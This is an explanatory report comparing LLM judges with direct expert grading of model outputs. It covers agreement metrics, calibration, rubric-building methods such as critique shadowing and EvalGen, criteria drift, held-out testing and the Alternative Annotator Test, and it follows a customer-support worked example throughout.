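# Calibrating LLM judges or having people grade every output

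## Two ways to spend an expert's time

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. To evaluate one, a team runs it on a set of inputs and grades the outputs. A few lines of code can sometimes do the grading, for instance when the right answer is a number. Grading advice, summaries and explanations takes judgment, so evaluators have traditionally paid people to do it. Since 2023, many teams have instead used a second language model, which together with its prompt is called an LLM judge. The prompt usually contains a rubric, which is a set of written criteria, often yes/no items with weights.

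Using an LLM judge changes how experts spend their time but doesn't remove the need for them, because someone still has to decide what the judge should reward and check whether it does.

Suppose a software company has 10,000 answers from its customer-support assistant and one support specialist with 20 hours free. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), nonexperts graded 47 school essays in about five hours and 48 biology answers in about four. At a similar pace of roughly ten an hour, the specialist could grade about 200 answers.

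One option is direct human grading, where the specialist grades a random sample of 200 answers and the score is the share that pass. If 160 pass, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200)). Nobody reads the other 9,800 answers. When the company updates the assistant next month, the specialist has to grade a new sample, since the old grades apply only to the old answers.

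The other option is to build a judge. The specialist might spend five hours writing a rubric and studying the judge's mistakes, five hours labelling 50 answers that the team uses to improve the judge (tuning labels), and ten hours labelling another 100 to measure how often it is wrong (calibration labels). The judge then grades all 10,000 answers, and next month's 10,000 as well. Both sets of labels are reference labels, which the team treats as correct when it tests the judge. The team has to keep the two sets separate because it has adjusted the judge until it does well on the 50 tuning labels, so the judge's results on them are poor evidence of how well it grades other answers.

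*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) is an example of this. The researchers built a judge that scores an answer from 0 to 5 by how many of the expert's teaching points it covers. They checked it against a subject expert's scores on a separate set of 100 answers, then used it to choose prompts and compare models from several providers.

### Measuring a judge against an expert

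Here are invented results for the specialist's 100 calibration labels.

| | Expert: good | Expert: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| Judge: fail | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of outputs on which judge and reference label coincide | (76 + 12) / 100 | 88% |
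| Kappa | Agreement adjusted for what chance alone would produce | (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) | 0.59 |
| Sensitivity | Share of truly good outputs that the judge passes | 76 / 80 | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of truly bad outputs that the judge fails | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| Judge bias | Judge's average score minus the expert's, for a given model | 84% − 80% | +4 points |

The 0.704 in the kappa row is the agreement expected by chance if the judge and the expert kept their own pass rates but assigned passes and fails at random. They would both pass an answer with probability 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.672 and both fail it with probability 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032, which add up to 0.704.

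The judge in the invented example agrees with the expert 88% of the time but passes eight in twenty bad answers. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, warns about the extreme case: if 90% of the outputs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time but catches no bad outputs. Such a judge has a kappa of zero. (Google treats a fail as the positive class, so its "recall" is specificity in the table above.) Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes a similar imbalance in an early test of GPT-3.5, which recognised over 95% of the summaries that were faithful to their source but only 30–60% of the unfaithful ones.

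Judge bias differs from agreement rate because errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that wrongly passed eight answers out of 100 and wrongly failed another eight would have no bias, even though its agreement rate would be lower, at 84%. Bias also depends on the model under evaluation. If the judge in the table graded a weaker assistant, with only half its answers good, and kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would pass 67.5% of all the answers, a bias of 17.5 percentage points.

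If the judge passes 84% of the 10,000 outputs it grades, the sampling margin is under one point, but the score is still an estimated four points too high. Having the judge grade more outputs shrinks the margin without reducing the bias. The four-point estimate is uncertain because it comes from 100 labels, and the true bias could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +11 points.

### Two things people call calibration

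Practitioners say they have "calibrated" a judge when they have done either of two quite different things.

Calibrating a judge sometimes means improving it. *TAG* (2026), which describes a framework for generating and testing documents with AI agents, defines the goal of calibration as making the judge's decisions match the expert's, and pursues it by optimising the judge's prompt against expert-labelled examples. In other work, calibrating means measuring the judge's errors and correcting its scores afterwards, without changing the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a correction for each metric that maps the judge's score to the expected human score. This method works best where human ratings are stable, because the correction has no fixed target when ratings depend on who gave them.

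A team can get a trustworthy average from a mediocre judge if it has measured the judge's errors. Without that measurement, it can't tell whether even an excellent judge is giving the right answer. In this report, "tuning labels" are used to improve a judge, and "calibration labels" are used to measure its errors.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument for moving expert effort away from grading is older than LLMs. In 2002, machine translation developers wanted to know each day whether a change had helped, but human evaluations took weeks or months. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained that these evaluations also used up "human labor that can not be reused". Their metric, BLEU, counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a machine translation also occur in translations by professionals, and penalizes translations that are too short. To test it, the IBM team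 had ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rate the output of three translation programs and two human translators. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the English speakers' ratings did.

Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, wrote that BLEU "shifts the effort from expert judges to professional translators". The translators produce the reference translations once, and every later evaluation reuses them, so scoring another system takes almost no extra work. Papineni reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU scores and human judgments for Chinese-to-English translation.

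Despite that correlation, translation researchers went on testing their metrics against people. Researchers also built a similar metric, ROUGE, for summaries. Twenty years later, Freitag, Rei and colleagues compared metrics with fresh expert ratings in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*. They put "Stop Using BLEU" in their subtitle because newer neural metrics did better. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that large LLMs were strong at scoring whole translation systems, but older metrics that use reference translations beat them on individual segments. The organisers of the annual translation competition still treat automatic scores as provisional. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they told participants that the official ranking would come from human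 evaluation, "which is more reliable".

LLM judges arrived in 2023 and removed the need for a reference text, because they can work from instructions alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared their judgments with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. It reported that strong models reached over 80% agreement, about the same as human experts reach with each other. That finding did a lot to make the practice respectable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (August 2026) cites a survey in which 92% of teams ran LLM judges in their software release pipelines.

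### What the laboratories advise

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model graders can handle open-ended answers, but their grades can vary between runs and need checking against people. Human graders set the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. Anthropic recommends using code where possible and LLM judges where necessary, aligning the judges closely with experts, and then using human review only occasionally. One of its examples, the video-editing company Descript, moved from manual grading to LLM judges that use criteria from the product team, with periodic human checks.

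Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* says of human grading, "Avoid if possible", and tells developers to prefer many questions with slightly noisier automated grading to a few that people grade by hand. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* calls human judgment the best available but too slow. It recommends using human judgment to calibrate automated scoring, then scaling up once the judge consistently agrees with people.

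The preference for volume is sound if "slightly noisier" means random error, which averages out over many items, but not if the judge leans in one direction, as the one in the table does. The advice therefore depends mostly on the accompanying instruction to test the judge's reliability before scaling.

### The case for the switch

Advocates of LLM judges tend to run several claims together. Separated, they come to five premises.

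1. *A team can put an expert's standards into a judge with limited effort.* Google asks for 30 to 50 expert-labelled samples with written reasons, plus 15 to 20 fresh ones for a final test. That is a few days' work at most.

2. *Agreement with experts shows that the judge is good.* OpenAI relies on the figure of over 80%. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that teams typically report agreement and then treat it as sufficient reason to replace people.

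3. *The judge's scores repeat better than people's do.* Yan calls LLM judges potentially more reliable than human annotators. But a judge can repeat a wrong grade perfectly, which is the worry behind *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study that had two judges score 300 responses three times each and compared the scores with those of nine human annotators.

4. *A team can correct the judge's remaining errors with few labels, at lower total cost.* The machine's share of the bill is certainly small. In *FLOWSTEP* (2026), a study of AI-written steps for software build scripts, judging 350 samples cost between $0.07 and $1.41 depending on the model, and Dev and colleagues estimate that their best judge cost over a thousand times less than nonexpert graders. Expert labels are another matter: *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's labelling time at up to $500 an hour. So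 this premise turns almost entirely on how many labels the correction needs.

5. *The judge stays valid as the graded models change.* Anthropic says that teams with evaluations in place can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Google tells developers to realign the judge whenever the model underneath it changes, or when the application's features change fundamentally.

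These premises aren't equally important. If the fourth holds, a team can tolerate a partial failure of the first, because it can measure a judge's errors and adjust for them. The fifth hardly matters for an evaluation that a team runs once. But the economic argument is then much weaker, because since BLEU it has relied on spreading a fixed cost over many evaluations, and here the whole cost of building the judge goes toward one.

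### The case for grading directly

Direct grading doesn't rely on a proxy, because the specialist's judgment is what the company wants to measure. When the specialist grades 200 random answers, the 5.5-point margin of error holds regardless of the assistant's style or how much it has changed since last month. If an LLM judge does the grading, the company must also make an assumption about how the judge's grades relate to the specialist's.

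Trust in an LLM judge is sometimes unwarranted. *The RAT* (2026), which models the evaluation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, started with 200 human-annotated samples and added judge annotations. Its judges passed too many bad outputs, and the researchers concluded that even large volumes of labels from such judges could not replace a modest amount of human annotation. In *FLOWSTEP*, the best judge had an agreement coefficient of 0.70 with the human labels, compared with 0.82 between humans.

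The other argument is that grading teaches the grader about the outputs. Anthropic favors automation, but says that reading transcripts builds intuition for how a system fails and catches subtle problems that automated checks miss. In an example from its own work, its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found faulty task descriptions and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With those faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%. That grader was code, but a bad criterion can go unnoticed just as easily in an LLM judge. Reading outputs can also change the expert's idea of what a good one is, an effect known as criteria drift.

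Even if both arguments are right, human reviewers get tired and disagree, and Dev and colleagues caution against treating human labels as a gold standard. The specialist in the example also still learns from reading 150 answers while building the judge. That learning stops in later months, when the judge keeps grading and nobody reads the answers.

Kim proposes a middle course in which the LLM judge assists human graders rather than replacing them. The judge grades every output, and people grade a subsample drawn more heavily from outputs where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. The specialist would then keep reading answers every month, and the company needs to know the smallest number that is enough.

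## How expert judgment is turned into an evaluator

Before the company can decide how few outputs its support specialist needs to read, it needs a judge that grades roughly as the specialist would. Premise 1 is that a team can build one with limited effort. Writing the judge's prompt is quick, but learning the specialist's standards takes much longer because experts often can't state them until they have read some outputs.

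### Building the judge

Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, calls his procedure critique shadowing and sets it out in hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. Combined with the held-out test that Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, recommend, it goes like this:

1. The team collects outputs that cover the situations the assistant will meet. Husain varies the feature, the scenario (say, an order number that doesn't exist) and the type of user. A language model can invent the users' questions if real ones are scarce, but the assistant itself has to answer them.
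2. An expert reads the outputs, marks each one pass or fail, and writes a critique explaining why. Husain starts with about 30 and goes on until new outputs stop revealing new kinds of failure.
3. The team fixes the obvious faults in the assistant and returns to step 2. A judge is an expensive way to detect an error that one more line in the assistant's prompt would remove.
4. The team groups the critiques into recurring failures and writes a yes/no rubric item for each. It also puts some of the graded outputs into the judge's prompt as examples, critiques included.
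5. The team splits the remaining labels into a tuning set and a held-out set. It revises the judge until sensitivity and specificity on the tuning set are acceptable.
6. The team runs the judge once on the held-out set and reports those results.

Husain insists on pass or fail because people don't agree on what separates a 3 from a 4. Husain and Shankar add that annotators choose the middle of a scale to avoid hard decisions, and that detecting differences between models takes larger samples with a scale than with pass or fail. The critique covers what the grade leaves out. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant cancels a flight on request without asking for confirmation. The answer passes because the user got what they wanted, but the critique notes the missing confirmation as a flaw. Husain wants critiques detailed enough for a new employee to follow, since the judge will have to learn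 from them too.

Recommendations differ somewhat on how many experts to use. Husain and Shankar favour a single "benevolent dictator" for most small and medium-sized companies, since one person's labels don't conflict with anyone else's. Google accepts one expert as a start but warns that the judge will inherit that person's biases. It prefers three experts, with the majority grade as the reference label, and says to keep rewriting the rubric until their agreement reaches a kappa of at least 0.61. A lone expert can roughly approximate this agreement check by regrading a random 10% of the outputs a week later without looking at the old grades.

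Husain's main case is Honeycomb, a software company whose Query Assistant turns plain-English questions into database queries. The expert was Phillip Carter, a Honeycomb employee. The judge's prompt contained a description of the query language, guidelines, and three example queries with critiques. In one example, a user had asked for the slowest trace (a trace records one request's path through a system). The query was marked bad because it found the longest duration but didn't group the results by trace, so the user couldn't have told which trace was slowest. Husain sent Carter spreadsheets of queries with the judge's critiques and verdicts, Carter wrote his own, and Husain revised the prompt. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed on more than 90% of queries. About half the queries were bad, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with Carter on only about 50%.

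The 90% agreement is encouraging, but Husain reports no held-out test for it, and Carter could see the judge's verdicts. Carter also said that reading the judge's reasoning had shown him he was inconsistent on some edge cases. So part of the rise in agreement may have come from Carter moving towards the judge. That would be an improvement if he became more consistent, but we can't tell from the 90% whether he did or simply deferred to the judge.

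As for "limited effort", Husain and Shankar say an LLM judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. They would build one only for failures that persist after the team has fixed the assistant's prompt. In their own projects, error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time. Much of that work would have been worth doing even without a judge. Husain calls the judge a "hack" for getting people to look at their data.

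### A vague criterion made specific

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria for several tasks, including advice on breakfast cereals. One language model proposed that the answer should include "a detailed assessment and potential impact of added sugars in the cereal". Two careful graders could disagree about whether almost any answer meets this criterion, because it doesn't specify how detailed the assessment must be or what it should conclude.

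A dietitian in the same study first specified that the answer should recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. After reading real outputs, the dietitian added that an answer should say "high", not "likely high", when added sugar exceeds that level.

Suppose a cereal contains 24% of the daily value of added sugar and the assistant calls it "likely high in added sugar". A judge using the model's criterion would probably pass the answer because it discusses sugar. The dietitian would fail it and might write, "The label gives the figure, so there's no reason to hedge, and a customer could read this as 'maybe fine'." The team can turn that critique into a rubric item: "If added sugar is above 20% of the daily value, does the answer call it high without hedging?" It can also add the failed answer and its critique to the judge's prompt as an example.

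The new item has a condition, a threshold and wording that a judge can look for. It will also produce new edge cases, and the rubric will grow as the dietitian settles them. For example, an answer might call the cereal "high for someone watching their blood sugar", and the dietitian would have to decide whether that counts as hedging.

### Why the final test needs fresh labels

Suppose a team writes ten versions of a judge's prompt, and each would agree with the expert on 80% of all answers. On 50 tuning labels, chance can move each version's score several points from 80%. If the versions err independently, the highest of the ten scores will average about 88%. The team keeps the top-scoring version and reports 88%, but it will agree with the expert on only 80% of new answers. Real versions of one prompt share many of their errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller. It grows with the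 number of versions and shrinks with the number of labels.

A cruder form of the same mistake is to test the judge on a graded answer that is already in its prompt as an example. The prompt contains the correct grade, so the test only measures whether the judge can copy it.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) studied whether models that turn data into sentences distort facts that look false. They graded 540 generated texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and repeatedly revised the prompt for an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, against those grades. On 108 held-out texts, DeepSeek's agreement with the human grades fell from 0.555 to 0.350, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Four other judge configurations used the same prompt, and none of them dropped by more than about 0.02. Kimi K3,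 for instance, went from 0.712 to 0.711.

The researchers attribute DeepSeek's fall to overfitting, which is plausible because it was the only model they had tuned the prompt on. But it was also the weakest judge on the tuning labels, so overfitting may not fully explain the fall. The choice of judge also affected their scientific result. The penalty for false-looking inputs was 0.177 points on the five-point scale with DeepSeek as judge and 0.049 with Kimi.

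A team can use held-out labels for only one final test. If it revises the judge after a bad result and tests again on the same labels, those labels have become tuning labels and the team needs new ones. In the running example, the 100 calibration labels serve as the held-out set. They include only 20 bad answers, so the judge's specificity of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points either way. At the same failure rate, Google's final exam of 15 to 20 samples would contain three or four bad answers, which is enough to expose a broken judge but too few to measure how well a working judge performs.

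### Other ways to put labels into a judge

Rewriting a prompt by hand is only one way to use expert labels.

In automatic prompt optimisation, which *TAG* uses, a program writes variants of the judge's prompt, scores each on the tuning labels, keeps the best and repeats. The ten-versions problem is inherent in this method, since an optimiser may compare dozens of prompts. With 50 labels, one answer changes the agreement rate by two points, so a team probably needs a few hundred before it can trust small improvements. Kochelka and colleagues had 540 and still saw a large drop. Husain has had little success with optimisers such as DSPy and usually adjusts prompts by hand. He and Shankar also make the more basic objection that an optimiser can improve a judge on known failures but can't discover new ones, so they would save it for the last bit of performance.

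A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. In soft prompt tuning, the team leaves the written prompt unchanged and places a short series of extra vectors, called a soft prompt, before the text. These vectors don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only them, not the rest of the model, until the model tends to output the human grade.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) adapts four small open models to human ratings, using 32 extra vectors for each. The data came from online-shopping conversations, where three people had rated each chatbot reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The models were trained on 9,615 replies and tested on 1,941. Agreement with the human ratings improved in all 12 combinations of model and quality. After training, Qwen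 3.5 9B, the largest of the four, outperformed two commercial GPT models on all three qualities.

Some of the starting scores were very poor, however. Llama 3.1 8B had apparently applied the toxicity scale partly in reverse. Its agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was −0.54, and reversing its ratings raised that to 0.39. Clearer instructions also produced much of the improvement without any training. When the researchers gave Qwen 3.5 9B the longer guideline written for the human annotators, its alpha on toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76. Soft prompts did better still, but Janusko and colleagues used the test set to choose the better of two training set-ups for their headline results, which is a mild case of the leak described above. Qwen's results barely changed across repeated training runs, so the leak probably doesn't account for much of its gain.

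At ten an hour, the support specialist would need about 24 working weeks to produce nearly 10,000 labels. The specialist may also be unable to check the standard the judge applies. Qwen 3.5 9B judged just as well after the researchers removed the written rubric, which means the vectors alone could encode the standard. An expert can read a rubric and object to an item, but can't do that with 32 lists of numbers.

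Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, so it requires access to them or a provider that offers fine-tuning. It adjusts far more numbers than a soft prompt does, so it generally needs many labels to keep the model from memorising them. Husain would rather fine-tune the product's main model. A fine-tuned judge can also go out of date as the models it grades change.

The fourth route leaves the judge untouched and fits a statistical model on top of its ratings. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, call theirs Bridge. For pass/fail grades, its simplest version is

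P(expert passes) = σ(z/β − α), where z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here p is the judge's own probability of a pass, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The team estimates α and β from expert labels. Suppose a judge is overconfident and lenient, and the fit gives β = 2 and α = 0.5. When the judge is 95% sure of a pass, z is 2.94, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the expert would pass the answer. A fuller version adds features such as answer length, so it can correct a judge that treats long answers differently than people do.

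The researchers tested Bridge with six judges on two public sets of human ratings, using between 20 and 320 labels and repeating each test ten times. The corrected ratings were consistently closer to the human ratings than the raw ones were, even without the extra features. Putting labelled examples into the judge's prompt did poorly by comparison. This counts slightly against critique shadowing, although Husain's examples include detailed critiques as well as grades.

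One of the six judges, Selene-1-Mini, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers fine-tuned for judging, but this training did not by itself make it weigh length as people do. Like plain Llama, it gave longer answers lower scores than people did. The estimated effect was smaller (−0.44 against −0.78 on one of the datasets), though the figures are only roughly comparable because each judge's scale affects them.

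For the specialist with 50 tuning labels, the realistic options are revising the prompt by hand and fitting something like Bridge. Only revising the prompt requires someone to write down what a good answer is. Bridge can detect that the judge is too lenient, but it can't identify which rubric item is missing.

### EvalGen

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool designed to produce useful checks from very few expert grades. EvalGen is built into ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts, and works in four stages.

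A language model (GPT-4 in the study) reads the prompt that the user wants to evaluate and suggests criteria, such as a word limit or the absence of personal information. The user edits, deletes or adds to them. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, each either a short Python function or a prompt for an LLM judge. While the tool runs these checks on the outputs, the user grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down. The tool then picks the check that best matches the grades for each criterion and shows a report card.

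Users won't grade many outputs, so EvalGen chooses which ones to show based on how often each check passes outputs. An output is probably bad if it fails a check that nearly all others pass, but failing a check that every output fails means little. The tool alternates between outputs that seem more and less likely to be bad, to get a mix of good and bad grades. In a comparison using 16 grades at a time, choosing outputs at random gave much less predictable results.

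The report card shows coverage, the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check, and the false failure rate, the share of good outputs that fail at least one check. If we treat the whole set of checks as one judge, coverage is its specificity and the false failure rate is one minus its sensitivity. Adding another check can never lower either number, so a long list of checks catches more bad outputs but also fails more good ones. EvalGen combines the two into an alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate.

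Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone. They used two tasks, extracting facts from 84 doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details and writing descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades, while EvalGen received 16 per task plus criteria that the researchers had confirmed.

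| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product task, choosing the criteria by hand clearly helped. SPADE wrote a function that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used an LLM judge to check that the whole description stayed positive. On the medical task, the human input only shortened the list of checks.

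Neither tool produced checks that a team could use to score a model. EvalGen's checks would have passed about 83% of the outputs on the medical task, where only 68% were good, and about 44% on the product task, where 51% were good. The test used 2024 models and only 16 grades, so a team today could expect better results. But choosing the best available check for each criterion doesn't guarantee a good one.

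The researchers then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each to evaluate a prompt. The prompt extracted up to three well-known people, places or organisations from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Eight of the nine were pleased with the suggested criteria, and one said the criteria cured writer's block. Opinions of the finished checks were much more divided. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, participants gave scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

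One reason was that participants meant different things by the same words. All nine had a criterion against hashtags, but one meant that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the hash sign. Both received the same Python check for the "#" character, which suited only the second participant. More grades would not have helped the first, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading.

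### Criteria drift

Participants' standards also shifted as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Another admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

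This is a serious objection to premise 1. If people discover their criteria only by grading, an expert who hasn't yet graded any outputs can't write a complete standard for a judge to apply.

Labels also become outdated if the specialist's standards drift during grading. Suppose the specialist relaxes a criterion after grading 30 of the 50 tuning answers, and the new standard would reverse three of the earlier grades. A judge that applied the new standard perfectly would then agree with only 47 of the 50 labels, and a team trying to close that gap would be teaching the judge a rule the specialist had abandoned.

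One response to criteria drift is to grade outputs and refine the criteria together, as Shankar and colleagues recommend. Critique shadowing already works this way, since the rubric comes from the critiques. Drift is therefore a much stronger argument against writing a rubric before grading any outputs than against building a judge.

Another option is to regrade. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers do this when they find an error in a batch of homework that their marking scheme doesn't cover. The specialist could regrade all 50 tuning answers in about five hours, or only those the changed criterion affects, which would usually take much less time.

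A team can also finalize the rubric after a set amount of reading. One of the nine participants thought everyone should have to look at 20 outputs first. Husain and Shankar suggest reading at least 100 and continuing until new outputs show no new failures. The specialist would produce the calibration labels only after the rubric is final, so that any drift in their standards before labeling shows up as measurable judge error. The measurement won't capture any drift after labeling.

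Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle. They argue that participants were adapting their criteria to a particular model's behaviour, so a new model could start the process again. They compare this to courts refining legal standards as new cases arrive. They may be right, but a study of nine people working for 40 minutes each can't show whether the drift fades after a day or a week. A team can still decide to stop revising the rubric while the expert has doubts about it.

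Drift affects direct human grading too. A specialist who grades 200 answers for a monthly score may well be stricter on the last 50 than on the first 50, and the change is easy to miss if nobody compares the grades with a written rubric. Moving expertise into a judge at least forces the team to consider whether the expert's standards have changed. So a weaker form of premise 1 seems right: a team can give a judge the standards an expert has reached after reading a fair number of outputs, and those standards will cover the kinds of failure that appeared in those outputs.

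### What experts know before they read anything

Szymanski and colleagues tested how much of an expert's standard exists before the expert reads any outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten lay people who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant was given three tasks from one field, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the task alone, then about 15 minutes revising them after reading three model outputs. Five language models went through the same two stages.

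The experts proposed many criteria before reading any outputs. Dietitians set limits on sugar, calculated safe calorie deficits and named diets to avoid. Lay people cared more about plain language, layout and cost. The language models mostly restated the task, with criteria such as "The response correctly states the quadratic formula". The models dated from 2024 and had only minimal instructions, so this is weak evidence about what current models could write.

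Reading outputs then changed the experts' criteria. Before reading, the dietitians had written none about whether an answer was understandable; afterwards, they averaged 4.2 each. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Some additions were corrections, as when a dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer had recommended it. Others seemed to be copied from the answers. Experts, lay people and models all added criteria for features they had just seen, such as bulleted lists.

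Szymanski and colleagues asked whether criteria drift is partly overfitting. A dietitian who asks for bullet points after reading three answers that use them may have learned something about good answers, or may just have got used to these ones. They therefore advise experts to write criteria from the task alone first, and to review outputs slowly later if the budget allows. Lay people can contribute during ordinary usability testing.

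Husain and Shankar give nearly the opposite advice, which is to write evaluators for "errors you discover, not errors you imagine". Some criteria can be written in advance, while others emerge only from reading outputs. A dietitian knows the safe level of sugar without reading a chatbot's answers, but nobody could have predicted that the chatbot would say "likely high" when the label gives the figure. Writing down the professional rules first takes the specialist perhaps an hour and records what they believed before the model could influence them. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test which kind of criteria produces more accurate judges, so the best order remains a matter of judgment.

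### Which tasks to give people

Computer scientist Laura Dietz argues in the University of New Hampshire paper *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that teams usually ask experts to do the wrong job. Often the LLM judge grades first and the expert corrects it. But people who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Dietz cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it even when it was wrong. A team that feeds the experts' corrections back into the judge is therefore training the judge partly on its own grades.

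Google recommends this arrangement to save experts' time, reasoning that checking a grade is faster than producing one. It probably is, but some of the speed may come from experts thinking less carefully. The Honeycomb project ran the same risk because Carter saw the judge's verdicts. A team could avoid most of this problem by having the expert grade each output before seeing the judge's critique, and by keeping both the original grade and any revision. The expert would still get the benefit Carter described, and the team could see how often the expert changed a grade after reading the critique.

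Grading independently removes the anchoring, but Dietz thinks people still do it badly. Giving a long answer a single score under a complicated rubric is tiring, and two graders will overlook different things. Pass/fail grades with critiques make this somewhat easier, but the expert still has to keep the whole rubric in mind.

Dietz prefers to have experts decide which pieces of information, known as nuggets, a good answer must contain, and to have the judge check whether each one is there. People who evaluate search systems have worked this way for over two decades. The programming-course judge in the previous section, which uses a list of teaching points, is similar. The method is appealing because experts know which facts matter, and the judge can check 10,000 answers for them without the fatigue that would affect a human grader.

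Dietz is developing tools of this kind and argues for nuggets in the piece without offering measurements. Nuggets are also subject to criteria drift, because an expert may realise that a fact is essential only after reading an answer that omits it. They suit some qualities better than others. For a question about refunds, the support specialist could list the deadline, the form and the exceptions in a few minutes. Curtness with an angry customer is harder to break into facts, so the specialist would probably still have to read some answers and say which ones fail.

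## What agreement with experts does and does not show

The company now has a rubric, a judge that applies it, and 100 fresh answers that the specialist has graded. The usual next step is to run the judge on those answers, measure how often it agrees with the specialist, and let it take over the grading if agreement is high enough. Premise 2 is that this test is sound.

One problem is deciding how much agreement is enough. An agreement rate of 80% would be excellent on a task where two experts agree 75% of the time, but poor on one where they agree 95% of the time. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue that researchers have no accepted rule for deciding from such figures whether a judge is good enough, and propose comparing the judge with people who do the same job.

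### The Alternative Annotator Test

The alt-test checks whether a judge agrees with a group of graders about as well as a member of the group does. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 outputs. Suppose the company borrows two more specialists, so Ana, Ben and Chloe all grade the same 100 answers.

1. The team sets Ana's grades aside. For each answer, it works out how many of the other two agree with the judge and how many agree with Ana.
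2. It counts who did better. Say the judge matches the others better on 8 answers, Ana does on 14, and they tie on 78. The judge does at least as well as Ana on 86% of answers, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 92%.
3. It tests whether the judge trails Ana by less than a margin, ε. The null hypothesis is that the judge's percentage is lower than Ana's by ε or more. If a paired t-test rejects this, the judge "wins" against Ana.
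4. It does the same for Ben and for Chloe, and corrects the results for having run several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the graders.

The margin, ε, exists because a judge is cheaper than a person, so a team may accept one that is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 when the graders are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the example, the judge trails Ana by six points. With ε = 0.2 it still beats her comfortably (t = −3.0), but with ε = 0.1 it doesn't (t = −0.9). The team should therefore choose the margin before it sees the grades. Because the margin is widest for experts, a judge can pass against them and still be noticeably worse than they are.

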